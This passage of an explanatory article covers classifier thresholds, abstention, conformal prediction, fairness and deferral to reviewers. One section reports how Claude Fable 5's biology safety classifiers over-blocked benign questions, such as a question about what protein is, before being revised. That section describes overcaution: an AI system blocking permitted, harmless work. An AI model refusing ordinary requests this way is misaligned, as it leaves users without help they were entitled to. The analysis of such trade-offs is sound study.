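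If the clinic keeps its threshold at a reading of 0, the error rate remains 14.8%, but only 39% of positive labels are correct, down from 85%. Labelling everyone negative would give an error rate of only 10%. Moving the threshold to 0.72 lowers the error rate to 6.1%, but the clinic then misses about half of its positive patients. If misses are worse than false alarms, the clinic should move the threshold less or not at all.

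The correction fails if the distribution of readings changes among positive patients or among negative patients, for instance because a new variant of the disease produces lower readings. The clinic then needs new labelled cases.

### Biology questions on Claude Fable 5

The AI company Anthropic had to weigh similar errors in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model. Automated classifiers check each request to Fable 5 for dangerous topics, including biology. If a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, a less capable model answers instead. The company calls this a fallback.

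Beneficial and dangerous biology overlap. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes a test with viruses that deliver gene therapies. Models of Fable 5's class were better than specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of such a virus's outer shell. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

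A decision threshold for biology questions is hard to set, partly because the questions range from schoolwork to weapons design with no obvious dividing line. The wording of a question also may not reveal its purpose, since a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack could type the same thing.

Anthropic sets its threshold apart from its cut point. In a diagram, it arranges requests from clearly benign to clearly harmful, with dual-use requests (those that could serve either purpose) next to the harmful ones. The classifier is supposed to flag dual-use and harmful requests, so the cut point lies between dual-use and benign requests. But Anthropic deliberately puts the threshold further towards the benign end. It calls the area in between a "safety margin" and blocks the requests there even though they are very likely benign.

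This definition affects what counts as an error. A virologist who gets a fallback for a routine question about a pathogen may consider it a false positive, but under Anthropic's definition the classifier was right, because virology is dual-use.

At launch, Anthropic set a safety margin so wide that it blocked almost all biology questions, and the company expected many false positives. It argued that misuse could be catastrophic, and according to its own tests, Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable elsewhere. The alternative was to withhold the model for weeks or months while Anthropic improved the classifier, which would also have kept the model from programmers and others who never ask about biology.

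The company had used a similar argument a year earlier. Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying it would "bias towards caution" with a model whose risk it couldn't rule out. This is reasonable if one kind of mistake does far more harm than the other and developers can relax the rule later. The argument is weaker for keeping a strict rule indefinitely, since false alarms keep adding up.

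Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers all topics, so people who used Fable 5 for biology must have triggered them far more often. Even 5% is probably much higher than the share of sessions that were dangerous. If one session in 10,000 were dangerous and the classifiers caught every one, one alarm in 500 would be correct at a 5% trigger rate. Blocking all these sessions would then make sense only if a miss did more than 499 times as much harm as an unnecessary fallback. That ratio isn't absurd for biological weapons, but the figure of one in 10,000 is invented and the true share could be much lower.

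### What users ran into

Reporters quickly found harmless questions that the classifier blocked. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) describes asking how misinformation about cancer spreads online and what types of cancer there are. Claude switched to Opus 4.8, the fallback model at the time, and displayed a notice that the safeguards might flag "safe, normal content". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered a switch the day after the launch, though the same question got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. The article judges Fable 5's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model.

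Anthropic had anticipated such complaints. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a company representative who conceded that "some benign requests" might be blocked at first. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) says that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some users reported sessions stopping in the middle of a task. These are anecdotes, and people are more likely to post about a silly refusal than about an ordinary answer, but they do show that the classifier flagged questions that nobody would place near the cut point.

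Blocked requests also complicated independent tests of Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that most evaluators used the model through its API, where a flagged question produced a refusal. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Opus 4.8 answered flagged questions instead. The tool recorded the switch in a separate log, so evaluators had to search it to find out which model they had tested.

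### The August revision

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. Anthropic says it first rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, and described benign uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research.

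In Anthropic's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 should now answer questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology much more often. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still lead to fallbacks, so Anthropic doesn't consider the model usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company also says false positives will "inevitably remain" within the safety margin.

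Some false positives result from a company's choice to block requests it considers very likely benign. The company could remove most of its false positives by giving up this safety margin, but some would remain as long as the text of a request doesn't determine which side of the cut point it belongs on.

### Fewer alarms or a better classifier

Changing the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, whereas a better classifier can reduce one kind without increasing the other. The worked example starts from a threshold of 1% and shows how much the consequences can differ when each method cuts false positives by 85%.

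| Change | Noise | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 37.8% | 0.03% |
| Higher threshold | 0.5 | 5.7% | 9.4% |
| Better instrument, with a new threshold | 0.07 | 5.7% | 0.03% |

A clinic that counted only its false alarms could not tell the last two rows apart. In the second row, however, it misses more than 300 times as many sick patients as before. Keeping false alarms at that level without the extra misses takes an instrument with about a seventh of the original noise, which is much harder to get than a new threshold.

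A change in what counts as positive is a third thing that can reduce alarms. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduces the next version of the model, reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. It attributes part of this drop to a decision to let users search for software vulnerabilities, but not develop exploits for them. The new rules allow requests that the old rules correctly blocked, so this part of the drop did not require better classification.

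More than one of these changes may have contributed to the 85% fall in biology. Anthropic retrained the classifier and says it now distinguishes benign requests from dual-use ones better, but its diagram also shows the decision boundary closer to the dual-use requests. The rewritten rules may have reclassified some requests too. The announcement gives no miss rate for either version, and a classifier that "generally" flags dangerous requests may let some through. The 85% fall is a real improvement if the new classifier misses no more than the old one did. Otherwise, its value depends on whether the benefit to ordinary users is worth the added risk.

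If the new classifier still flags everything it should, the 85% figure means that at least 85% of the biology fallbacks in the test were false positives at the old classifier's launch setting. To find out what has changed since, someone would have to run both versions on the same set of requests, including dangerous ones, and publish both error rates. Comparing fallbacks in ordinary use would be less reliable, because biologists who tire of being blocked may stop asking, which would reduce fallbacks even if the classifier hadn't changed.

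Moving the threshold would not necessarily have been wrong. The company chose the launch setting hurriedly, under uncertainty, and may have later concluded that it was stricter than was justified. But moving it would be a decision about how much risk to accept, which outsiders can reasonably dispute, whereas nobody would object to a classifier that made fewer errors of both kinds.

### A weaker model instead of a refusal

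The decision rule so far has covered only two responses, but a system can have more. Anthropic's fallback, an answer from Opus instead of Fable 5, lies between a full answer and a refusal. Anthropic argues that this is "a far better experience" than being turned away. The fallback gives a harmless user a somewhat worse answer and gives a malicious user less help than Fable 5 could have given.

A third response changes the best thresholds. The costs below are invented, with the refusal of a harmless request as the unit.

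| Response | Cost if the request is harmless | Cost if it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0 | 99 |
| Answer from a weaker model | 0.2 | 5 |
| Refusal | 1 | 0 |

For each response, the expected loss is (1 − p) times the first number plus p times the second. If the system can only answer fully or refuse, it should refuse above a probability of 1%. If it can also use the weaker model, it should answer fully below 0.21%, use the weaker model from 0.21% to 13.8%, and refuse above that. At a probability of 1%, the weaker model's expected loss is 0.25, compared with 0.99 for either of the other responses.

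A mild response makes it sensible to intervene in more cases. If refusal were the only alternative, some of the requests that get a fallback would have been answered in full and others refused. A system with fallbacks can therefore have more false positives than one with refusals and still do less harm to its users. The same reasoning applies to a better fallback model. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that biology requests now go to Opus 5. If Opus 5 answers harmless questions better than Opus 4.8 did, each false alarm does less harm, which by itself would justify a stricter threshold. But a more capable fallback may also help a malicious user more, which would increase the harm in the last column.

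The fallback has drawbacks too. After a switch, the conversation stays with Opus until the user changes back, and the original question may then trigger another fallback because it is still in the conversation. The classifiers also check files, search results and other material that the model reads, so a user can trigger one without typing anything about biology. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. If Opus's own safeguards also block the request, neither model answers.

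Anthropic charges for biology requests that the classifier blocks before Fable 5 has written anything. It says charging for them helps disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It also says that biology is among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but gives no figures. That may not reassure researchers with dual-use questions, since the company doesn't count their blocked requests as false positives.

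### Using information about the user

Information about the sender can distinguish a researcher from an attacker when the text of the request does not. In the earlier example, one request in 10,000 was dangerous, and an alarm raised the probability to 9%. The alarm multiplies the odds by 990 (99% divided by 0.1%). If only one request in a million from verified laboratories is dangerous, the same alarm raises the probability to 0.1%. With a threshold of 1%, the system should block the request from an unknown user but answer the same request from a verified laboratory.

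Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that the company is working to include "account trust signals" in its safeguards. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations access to its most capable models for their own research, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that life scientists can apply for access to that model's advanced capabilities. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a similar scheme. It acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers, and says that OpenAI offers selected institutions a less restricted service after checking their biosafety and security controls.

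Verification is also a form of classification and can make errors. A careless check could admit someone dangerous, and a check based on institutional affiliation could exclude a competent scientist at a small or unfamiliar institution. Researchers without special access still depend on the general threshold. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says that those in biology and chemistry will remain limited to Opus-class models for now.

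## Letting the classifier abstain

A classifier doesn't have to label every case. When a reading is close to the threshold, the clinic's software could return no label and leave the patient to a doctor or a further test. Abstaining lowers the error rate among the cases that do get a label. But it doesn't prevent high-confidence mistakes, and some groups of patients may get a label much less often than others.

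### Chow's rule

Suppose that an error costs 1, a correct label costs nothing, and abstaining costs c. If the most likely label has a probability of p, giving that label costs 1 − p on average. The classifier should therefore

abstain when p < 1 − c.

This is Chow's rule, and 1 − c is the confidence cutoff. C. K. Chow, an early pattern-recognition researcher, analysed the trade-off between errors and abstentions in 1957 and 1970. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, credits him with starting the study of confidence-based abstention.

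The penalty c represents the consequences of abstaining, such as a delay or an hour of a specialist's time. With two labels, the more likely one has a probability of at least 0.5, so abstaining is never better than choosing that label if c is 0.5 or more.

Chow's rule can also be expressed as a reward. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model 1 − τ points for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". If an answer has probability p of being correct, it scores p − τ on average, so answering is better than abstaining when p is above τ. This is Chow's rule with c = 1 − τ. Many tests instead give zero points for both mistakes and abstentions, which is equivalent to c = 1 and makes guessing the best strategy every time.

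If the two kinds of error carry different penalties, the range of probabilities in which the classifier should abstain is not centered on 50%. With a penalty of 9 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.3 for an abstention, it should abstain when the probability of a positive is between 3.3% and 70%.

In the worked example, with equal costs for both errors and c = 0.1, the classifier abstains when its top probability is below 90%. This happens for readings between −0.72 and 0.72, which make up 48% of cases. The error rate is 2.5% on the remaining cases, compared with 14.8% when the classifier labels every case. It would have mislabelled 28% of the withheld cases. Per 1,000 patients, abstention prevents 134 errors but also withholds 344 correct labels. The total cost still falls from 148 to 61, because an error costs ten times as much as an abstention.

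### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of cases the classifier labels, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. A higher cutoff reduces both in the worked example.

| Cost of abstaining | Confidence cutoff | Coverage | Selective risk | Error rate if it had labelled the withheld cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 50% | 100% | 14.8% | – |
| 0.3 | 70% | 79% | 8.2% | 40% |
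| 0.2 | 80% | 67% | 5.3% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 52% | 2.5% | 28% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 41% | 1.2% | 24% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 24% | 0.2% | 19% |

Each reduction in selective risk reduces coverage more than one might expect. Lowering the risk from 2.5% to 1.2% means abstaining on another 11% of all cases, more than 90% of which the classifier would have labeled correctly.

A developer can also choose the coverage first. If doctors have time to examine only a fifth of the patients, the clinic needs a coverage of 80% and has to accept a selective risk of about 8%. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes this approach, in which developers train the classifier and then estimate the cutoff that gives the target coverage.

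Coverage (the share of questions a model answers) and accuracy on those questions are informative only together. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first answers 0.05% of all questions wrongly, and the second answers 72% correctly. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to answer, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was surest about. The paper therefore compares models at the same coverage.

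Selective risk is also an average. At a cutoff of 90%, the classifier in the worked example misclassifies nearly 10% of patients with a reading of 0.73 but only 0.02% of those with a reading of 2.

### A guaranteed error rate

The selective risks in the table follow from known distributions. With real data, a developer has to estimate the risk from labelled cases, and the estimate may be too low by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, allow for this with a method that needs only a trained classifier and a fresh sample of labelled cases that played no part in its training:

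1. Choose the highest acceptable selective risk and the acceptable chance δ that the guarantee fails.
2. Try a confidence cutoff, and count the n held-out cases that would get a label and the k errors among them.
3. Calculate the highest true error rate b that is still plausible given those counts.
4. If b is below the acceptable risk, try a lower cutoff to gain coverage. Otherwise, try a higher one.

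The bound b is the error rate at which k or fewer errors in n cases would be very unlikely. It solves

Σ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / t, summed over j from 0 to k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n, and t is the number of cutoffs tried. Every extra attempt is another chance for a lucky sample to make a bad cutoff look good, which is why δ is divided by t. The search halves the list of candidate cutoffs each time, so 1,000 held-out cases require only ten attempts.

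Suppose the clinic has 1,000 held-out patients and wants a selective risk of at most 5%, accepting a 5% chance that this guarantee fails. At the 90% cutoff, about 522 patients get a label and 13 of those labels are wrong. The observed error rate is 2.5%, but the upper bound on the true rate is 4.8%, so the cutoff barely meets the 5% limit. With ten times as many patients and the same proportions, the bound would be about 3.2%.

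Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs with a network that was 93.5% accurate. They used about 5,000 images to choose cutoffs and another 5,000 to check them, and set δ to 0.1%. For a target error rate of 1%, the network labelled 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of them wrong. For a target of 5%, it labelled 96.0% and got 4.9% wrong. The published bounds look too tight, however. At the 1% target, the network made about 31 errors on the 3,900 images it labelled in the sample used to choose cutoffs. The formula gives a bound of roughly 1.5% for those counts, but the paper lists 0.99%.

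*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies the same idea to answers from language models. Its method also estimates the error rate on held-out questions, adds a margin in case that sample understates the true rate, and picks the cutoff that lets the model answer the most questions while the total stays within the target.

The guarantee assumes that the held-out cases and future cases are drawn independently from the same population. It applies to labelled cases on average, because the held-out sample shows only how many labels were wrong overall. A guarantee for patients with a reading of 0.73 would need many held-out patients with that reading, and an input as detailed as a photograph usually has no exact match in the sample.

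### A set of labels

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. To reach 95% with 999 held-out patients, the clinic can proceed as follows:

1. For each held-out patient, subtract the probability that the classifier gave to the true label from 1. The result is small when the classifier favoured the right label and large when it favoured the wrong one.
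2. Sort the 999 results and take the 950th smallest as the limit.
3. For a new patient, return every label for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the limit.

Before anyone looks at the results, the new patient's true label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order, so it has a 95% chance of being among the first 950, in which case the set includes it. This argument works for any classifier, but a bad one will often return sets that contain every label.

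The only assumption is that the new patient could equally well have been any of the held-out patients. Statisticians call this exchangeability, and it fails if the population or the instrument changes.

In the worked example, the limit is about 0.75, so the set includes every label with a probability of at least 25%. Readings between −0.37 and 0.37 get both labels, so the classifier in effect abstains on 26% of patients. The other 74% get one label, and 6.8% of those labels are wrong. This exceeds 5% because the 5% is an average over all patients, including those who get both labels, whose sets can't be wrong. A patient with a reading of 0.4 gets the single label "positive", which is wrong 24% of the time.

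Terven and colleagues point out a related problem with conformal methods that decide whether to release an answer. These methods can limit the chance that a question leads to a wrong released answer, but that is different from the error rate among released answers. At the 90% cutoff in the worked example, the first figure is 1.3% and the second is 2.5%. The gap can be much larger when the method answers only a small share of questions.

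With more than two classes, a set of possible labels can be more useful than an abstention. If the roadside camera returns "clear or hazy", a driver knows, within the limits of the guarantee, that visibility is at least 180 metres.

### Learning when to abstain

Chow's rule is optimal if the classifier's probabilities are correct. If they aren't, a confidence cutoff may be the wrong way to decide when to abstain. Corinna Cortes, Giulia DeSalvo and Mehryar Mohri proved in 2016, according to Mao, that usually no cutoff gives the best result unless the classifier is already the best possible one.

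A variation on the worked example shows how this can happen. Suppose half of the readings come from a good instrument with a noise of 0.25 and half from a poor one with a noise of 1. For both, the best label is "positive" above 0 and "negative" below it. But if the software measures confidence only by a reading's distance from 0, it has to abstain over the same range for both instruments. With c = 0.1, the best range is within about 1.2 of 0, at a total cost of 88 per 1,000 patients. The software then abstains on many reliable readings and labels many unreliable ones. A rule that also took the instrument into account would abstain within 0.33 of 0 for the good instrument and within 1.81 for the poor one, reducing the cost to 62.

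Developers can train a system to find such a rule, and Mao describes two main ways to do so. One is to train a second function alongside the classifier to decide whether to accept its label. The other is to add "abstain" to the list of labels and choose it when it scores highest. But the example also suggests the simpler remedy of including the instrument in the probability calculation. A cutoff on the corrected probability would then be optimal again.

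Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models gain from learned abstention in a way that better confidence scores couldn't match. They split the error rate at a fixed coverage into two abilities, answering and distinguishing. If r₀ is the error rate of the original model when it answers everything, and φ is the coverage, then

selective risk = r₀/φ − A − D · (1 − φ)/φ.

Here A is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

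Suppose a model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong and then withholds 200 answers, 120 of which would have been wrong. D is 120/200, or 60%. The remaining 800 answers include 180 errors, so the selective risk is 22.5%. If training also corrects 40 more of those 800 answers than it makes wrong, A is 40/800, or 5%, and the selective risk falls to 17.5%, even though the model is no better at deciding when to abstain.

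Zhang and colleagues found roughly this when they compared TruthRL, a training method that rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones but not abstentions, with confidence cutoffs applied to the same models without that training. The tests covered three models and three sets of factual questions. At the same coverage, TruthRL had an average selective risk of 26.9%, compared with 31.3% for a cutoff on one of the better confidence scores. That score measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly.

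| Method | Withheld answers that would have been wrong (D) | Net gain from better answers (A) |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff on the average probability of the answer's words | 59.5% | 0 |
| Cutoff on agreement between repeated answers | 84.6% | 0 |
| TruthRL | 84.3% | 5.1% |

The cutoff on the better confidence score identified wrong answers as well as the trained model did. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving better answers.

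Zhang and colleagues then trained models only to answer correctly and afterwards added a cutoff based on a small program that estimates from a model's internal activity whether an answer is right. The average selective risk was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other abstention methods. The advantage over TruthRL came from one of the three models, Qwen3-8B, and the new method did slightly worse on average on the other two. A cutoff is also easier to adjust. When the researchers retrained TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, its coverage varied by less than five points in eight of nine settings.

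The experiments used short factual questions and models with seven or eight billion parameters, so learned abstention may still have advantages in other settings. But a study that reports fewer errors after abstention training should show that the model didn't simply learn to answer better.

### Language models in 2026

A system that decides whether to release a language model's answer is itself a classifier with two labels, "probably right" and "probably wrong". Terven and colleagues trained one for Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, on 8,000 of the model's answers to 2,000 trivia questions. They compared it with a simpler method that prompts Qwen3-14B to judge whether its answer is true and calibrates the reply. On new questions from the same collection, TriviaQA, with required confidence levels of 65% and 85%, the trained classifier released an average of 30.9% of answers, compared with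 20.2% for the simpler method. The overall error rate among released answers was 14.5%, compared with 23.0% for the simpler method.

On another collection, NQ-Open, the selector beat the simpler method but earned fewer points than a system that never answered. At a required confidence of 85%, a system earns points overall only if more than 85% of the answers it releases are right. The selector had learned its probabilities from TriviaQA, and nobody recalibrated them for the new questions. Automatic grading may also have counted some valid answers as wrong because their wording differed from the reference. Training the language model itself to abstain gave no consistent improvement.

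Asking a model to check its own answers can work well on one task and poorly on another. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions, where a model acts as an ordinary classifier. When a Qwen model with seven billion parameters answered 80% of the science questions and abstained on the rest, its error rate was 27.1% with self-checking and 36.9% with a cutoff on the average probability of the answer's words. If the developer allowed an error rate of 10%, self-checking let the model answer 46% of the questions instead of 1%. Self-checking helped less on questions about common misconceptions, where a model that has learned the misconception is likely to approve its own wrong answer. The error rate at 80% coverage fell only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and a cutoff on the total probability of the words did better, at 37.5%.

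In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) had six language models break scientific claims into the conditions that must hold for them to be true. A separate program compared each condition with the available evidence. The system labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", or abstained if its confidence was low. Accuracy differed little between the six models. Abstaining greatly reduced errors when the system still labelled a moderate share of the claims.

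The system's confidence, however, comes from whichever essential condition has the clearest evidence for or against it. If a claim has two essential conditions, one with strong support and one with no evidence, the system labels it "not enough information" with high confidence, even though that confidence comes from the supported condition. A score that measured how well the evidence supports the final label would be a better basis for abstention.

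A language model can also abstain partway through an answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that estimates, after each piece of text, the chance that the finished answer will be right, and stops when that chance falls below the reward for abstaining. On hard mathematics problems, the small model Phi-3 was right 16% of the time when it answered everything. When it abandoned 90% of its attempts, it was right on 64% of the rest, compared with 34% for the other abstention methods in the study. The model writes solutions rather than choosing labels from a fixed list, but the decision to stop uses the same comparison of expected values.

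### Errors that pass the cutoff

Abstention catches errors only when the classifier's confidence is low. The patient with a different disease and a reading of 6 would still be labelled "positive", and a held-out sample doesn't help if nobody in it had that disease.

Raising the cutoff may not even improve average accuracy on the cases the classifier still labels. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that raising it never lowers accuracy if the classifier is right no more often, on average, within any band of confidence than above it. For example, it must be right no more often on cases with 70% to 80% confidence than on cases above 80%. If the condition fails for any band, raising the cutoff from the bottom of that band to the top lowers accuracy. Developers can check the condition on held-out data before they rely on a cutoff.

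Doku also studied film recommendations, where the number of past ratings worked as a measure of confidence when the problem was a lack of data about a user or film. It failed when tastes had changed over time, because a film can have thousands of outdated ratings. Raising the confidence cutoff then lowered accuracy as often as abstaining at random did. Measures that accounted for recent ratings or disagreement between models did better but didn't remove the problem.

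The guarantees also fail when the inputs change. Suppose the clinic's replacement instrument again gives readings that are 0.5 too high, while the software still abstains between −0.72 and 0.72. The selective risk rises from 2.5% to 7.4%, well above the clinic's calculated bound of 4.8%. Coverage also rises, from 52% to 56%, because the shift moves many patients out of the abstention range. A manager who monitored only the number of withheld cases would think the software had improved. The clinic therefore also needs to check a random sample of the cases the software labels.

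### Unequal effects on groups

Abstention can help most patients but do almost nothing for those who need it most. Suppose the classifier that relies on both the clinic's stamp and the reading now abstains when its confidence is below 90%.

| Patients | Error rate without abstention | Coverage with abstention | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamp matches the class (95% of patients) | 0.5% | 93% | 0.03% |
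| Stamp doesn't match (5% of patients) | 59% | 46% | 55% |
| Everyone | 3.4% | 90% | 1.4% |

The overall error rate falls by more than half. But the classifier now labels fewer than half of the patients whose stamp is misleading, and most of those labels are still wrong. When the stamp and the reading conflict, the classifier's confidence is often low, so it abstains. Its confidence is high when the reading is weak enough that the stamp determines the label, and for these patients that label is wrong.

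*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports this pattern in five datasets. In one, classifiers learned to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube and miss patients who don't have one. Diagnosis matters most for these patients, because they may not have had treatment yet.

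Average accuracy improved in all five datasets as the cutoff rose. In a task that compared pairs of sentences, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second-worst when coverage fell to half. When the classifier sorted photographs of faces by hair colour, accuracy for the worst group fell.

To explain such falls, Jones and colleagues give each case a margin, which is the classifier's confidence, counted as positive if the label is right and negative if it is wrong. Abstention removes the cases with margins near zero. Suppose one group's margins follow a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The classifier labels about 84% of that group correctly, and abstaining on cases with margins between −1 and 1 raises this to 96%. If another group's mean is −0.5, the same cutoff lowers accuracy from 31% to 18%, because more of the confident labels are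 wrong than right.

Jones and colleagues found that abstention improved every group's accuracy when they first trained the classifier to be about equally accurate on all groups. This training requires knowing which group each training case belongs to, and developers often don't have that information.

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, measured coverage (the share of images a model labels rather than abstains on) as well as accuracy. They tested three pretrained vision-language models on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds against land or water backgrounds, measuring confidence by the difference between the two labels' scores and aiming for 80% coverage. Coverage for the least-covered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below overall coverage, depending on the model. Using the higher score instead reduced the gap to 4 to 6 points but raised the overall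 error rate by about 2 points.

On another collection, NICO++, which shows 60 kinds of object in six settings, the same change raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points. Sahoo and colleagues also compared the change with adding random noise to the confidence, which evens out coverage because a completely random choice favours no group. For one of the three models, the noise gave an equally small gap with fewer errors. They prove that coverage is equal at every cutoff only if confidence has the same distribution in every group, which is unlikely when some groups are harder to classify.

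Small groups can lose coverage even if the classifier is equally good at recognising them. O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, use a standard estimate for the chance of a positive in a group of N people, K of whom were positive:

(K + 1) / (N + 2).

The estimate is 1% if none of 100 people were positive, and 20% if none of three were. A classifier that used these estimates and required 90% confidence would label new members of the larger group negative and abstain on new members of the smaller one. In a widely used dataset of census records, 37% of non-white people belong to groups of 25 or fewer who share all their recorded characteristics, compared with 9% of white people. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can amplify disparities when uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups.

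O'Neill and Costello propose using evidence from broader groups to label people in small ones. Their classifier abstains only when the evidence rules out both labels for a whole group. If 50 of 100 people with identical records are positive, either label would be wrong for half of them, and more records of the same kind wouldn't help. A classifier with a confidence cutoff would also abstain here, but it wouldn't distinguish this group from a group of three people with hardly any evidence about them.

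### Two boundaries instead of one

Adding a "don't know" option replaces the jump from "negative" to "positive" with two new ones. In the worked example, a patient with a reading of 0.71 gets no label, while one with a reading of 0.73 is labelled "positive". The people who run the clinic have little reason to worry about this, since labelling and abstaining have the same expected loss, 0.1, at a reading of 0.72. But the difference may matter to the patients if one starts treatment today and the other waits a month for a specialist.

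Noise also moves patients across the new boundaries. If the clinic measures everybody twice and labels each reading separately, 20% of patients get two different labels without abstention. With abstention between −0.72 and 0.72, 33% get two different results, but most of these are a label and a "don't know". Only 0.4% of all patients get opposite labels.

Adding "probably positive" and "probably negative" would make each jump smaller and create two more. Nor does abstention escape Lamport's principle about deadlines.

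## Sending hard cases to human reviewers

When a classifier abstains, somebody else usually has to decide. At the 90% cutoff, the clinic's software withholds a label from 48% of patients and would have mislabelled 28% of that group. A doctor who sees only the same reading will also be wrong at least 28% of the time, because no rule for turning that reading into a label does better. The clinic would then be paying for a review that prevents no errors.

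### What a reviewer can add

The doctor can obtain new information, for example by measuring again. Suppose the doctor takes a second, independent reading from each withheld patient and uses the average of the two. The error rate falls from 28% to 20% among these patients and from 14.8% to 10.9% among all patients. Measuring every patient twice would lower the overall rate only slightly further, to 10.8%, so nearly all the benefit of a second reading comes from the withheld half.

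A reviewer can also make better use of the same information than the classifier does. Where the clinic's stamp has become meaningless, a doctor who ignores it would be wrong on 14.8% of the records, compared with 30.0% for the classifier that relies on it. A person looking at the roadside camera's photograph may notice the snow on the lens. But a classifier that relies on a misleading cue is often confident, so many of the cases where a person could help most are never sent for review.

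Another measurement won't settle whether this air counts as "clear" in the everyday sense, but an institution can authorise somebody to decide. The decision extends the definition to a case it didn't cover, and it is useful mainly if later reviewers follow it. Reviewers who each decide alone will put the cut point in different places, as the retina experts did.

### When to defer

Passing a case to a person or another system is called deferral, and *learning to defer* is the study of systems that learn when to do it. Suppose an error costs 1 and a review costs k, whoever turns out to be right. The system should

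defer when P(reviewer wrong) + k < P(classifier wrong).

In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), the system defers if the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. Both probabilities are for the case at hand, not averages over all cases. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) adds a fee for consulting each expert.

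Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every abstention, so it sends reviewers the cases whose classification is uncertain. The table compares this rule with learning to defer, using four invented kinds of case and a review penalty of 0.05.

| Kind of case | Classifier wrong | Reviewer wrong | Confidence cutoff of 90% | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred image that nobody can read | 45% | 45% | Defer | Keep |
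| Rare condition that specialists know | 30% | 5% | Defer | Defer |
| Faint pattern that people see badly | 20% | 25% | Defer | Keep |
| Common case with a slightly misleading cue | 8% | 1% | Keep | Defer |

If the four kinds are equally common, the confidence cutoff sends three-quarters of the cases to reviewers and the final error rate is 20.8%. Learning to defer sends half of the cases to reviewers, and its final error rate is 17.8%.

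The same thing happens in the worked example. A second measurement cuts the chance of error from 50% to 27% at a reading of 0, from 26% to 20% at 0.36, and from about 10% to 9% at 0.72. If a review costs 5% as much as an error, the clinic should therefore defer only readings within about 0.38 of 0. It would then defer 27% of patients instead of 48%, and the overall error rate would be 11.4% instead of 10.9%.

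To apply the rule, a system has to predict when the reviewer will be right. One common method, which Mou and colleagues describe, treats "defer" as an extra label. The training data record the true label of each case and the reviewer's answer, and the loss is

−ln(probability of the true label) − [1 if the reviewer was right, otherwise 0] · ln(probability of "defer").

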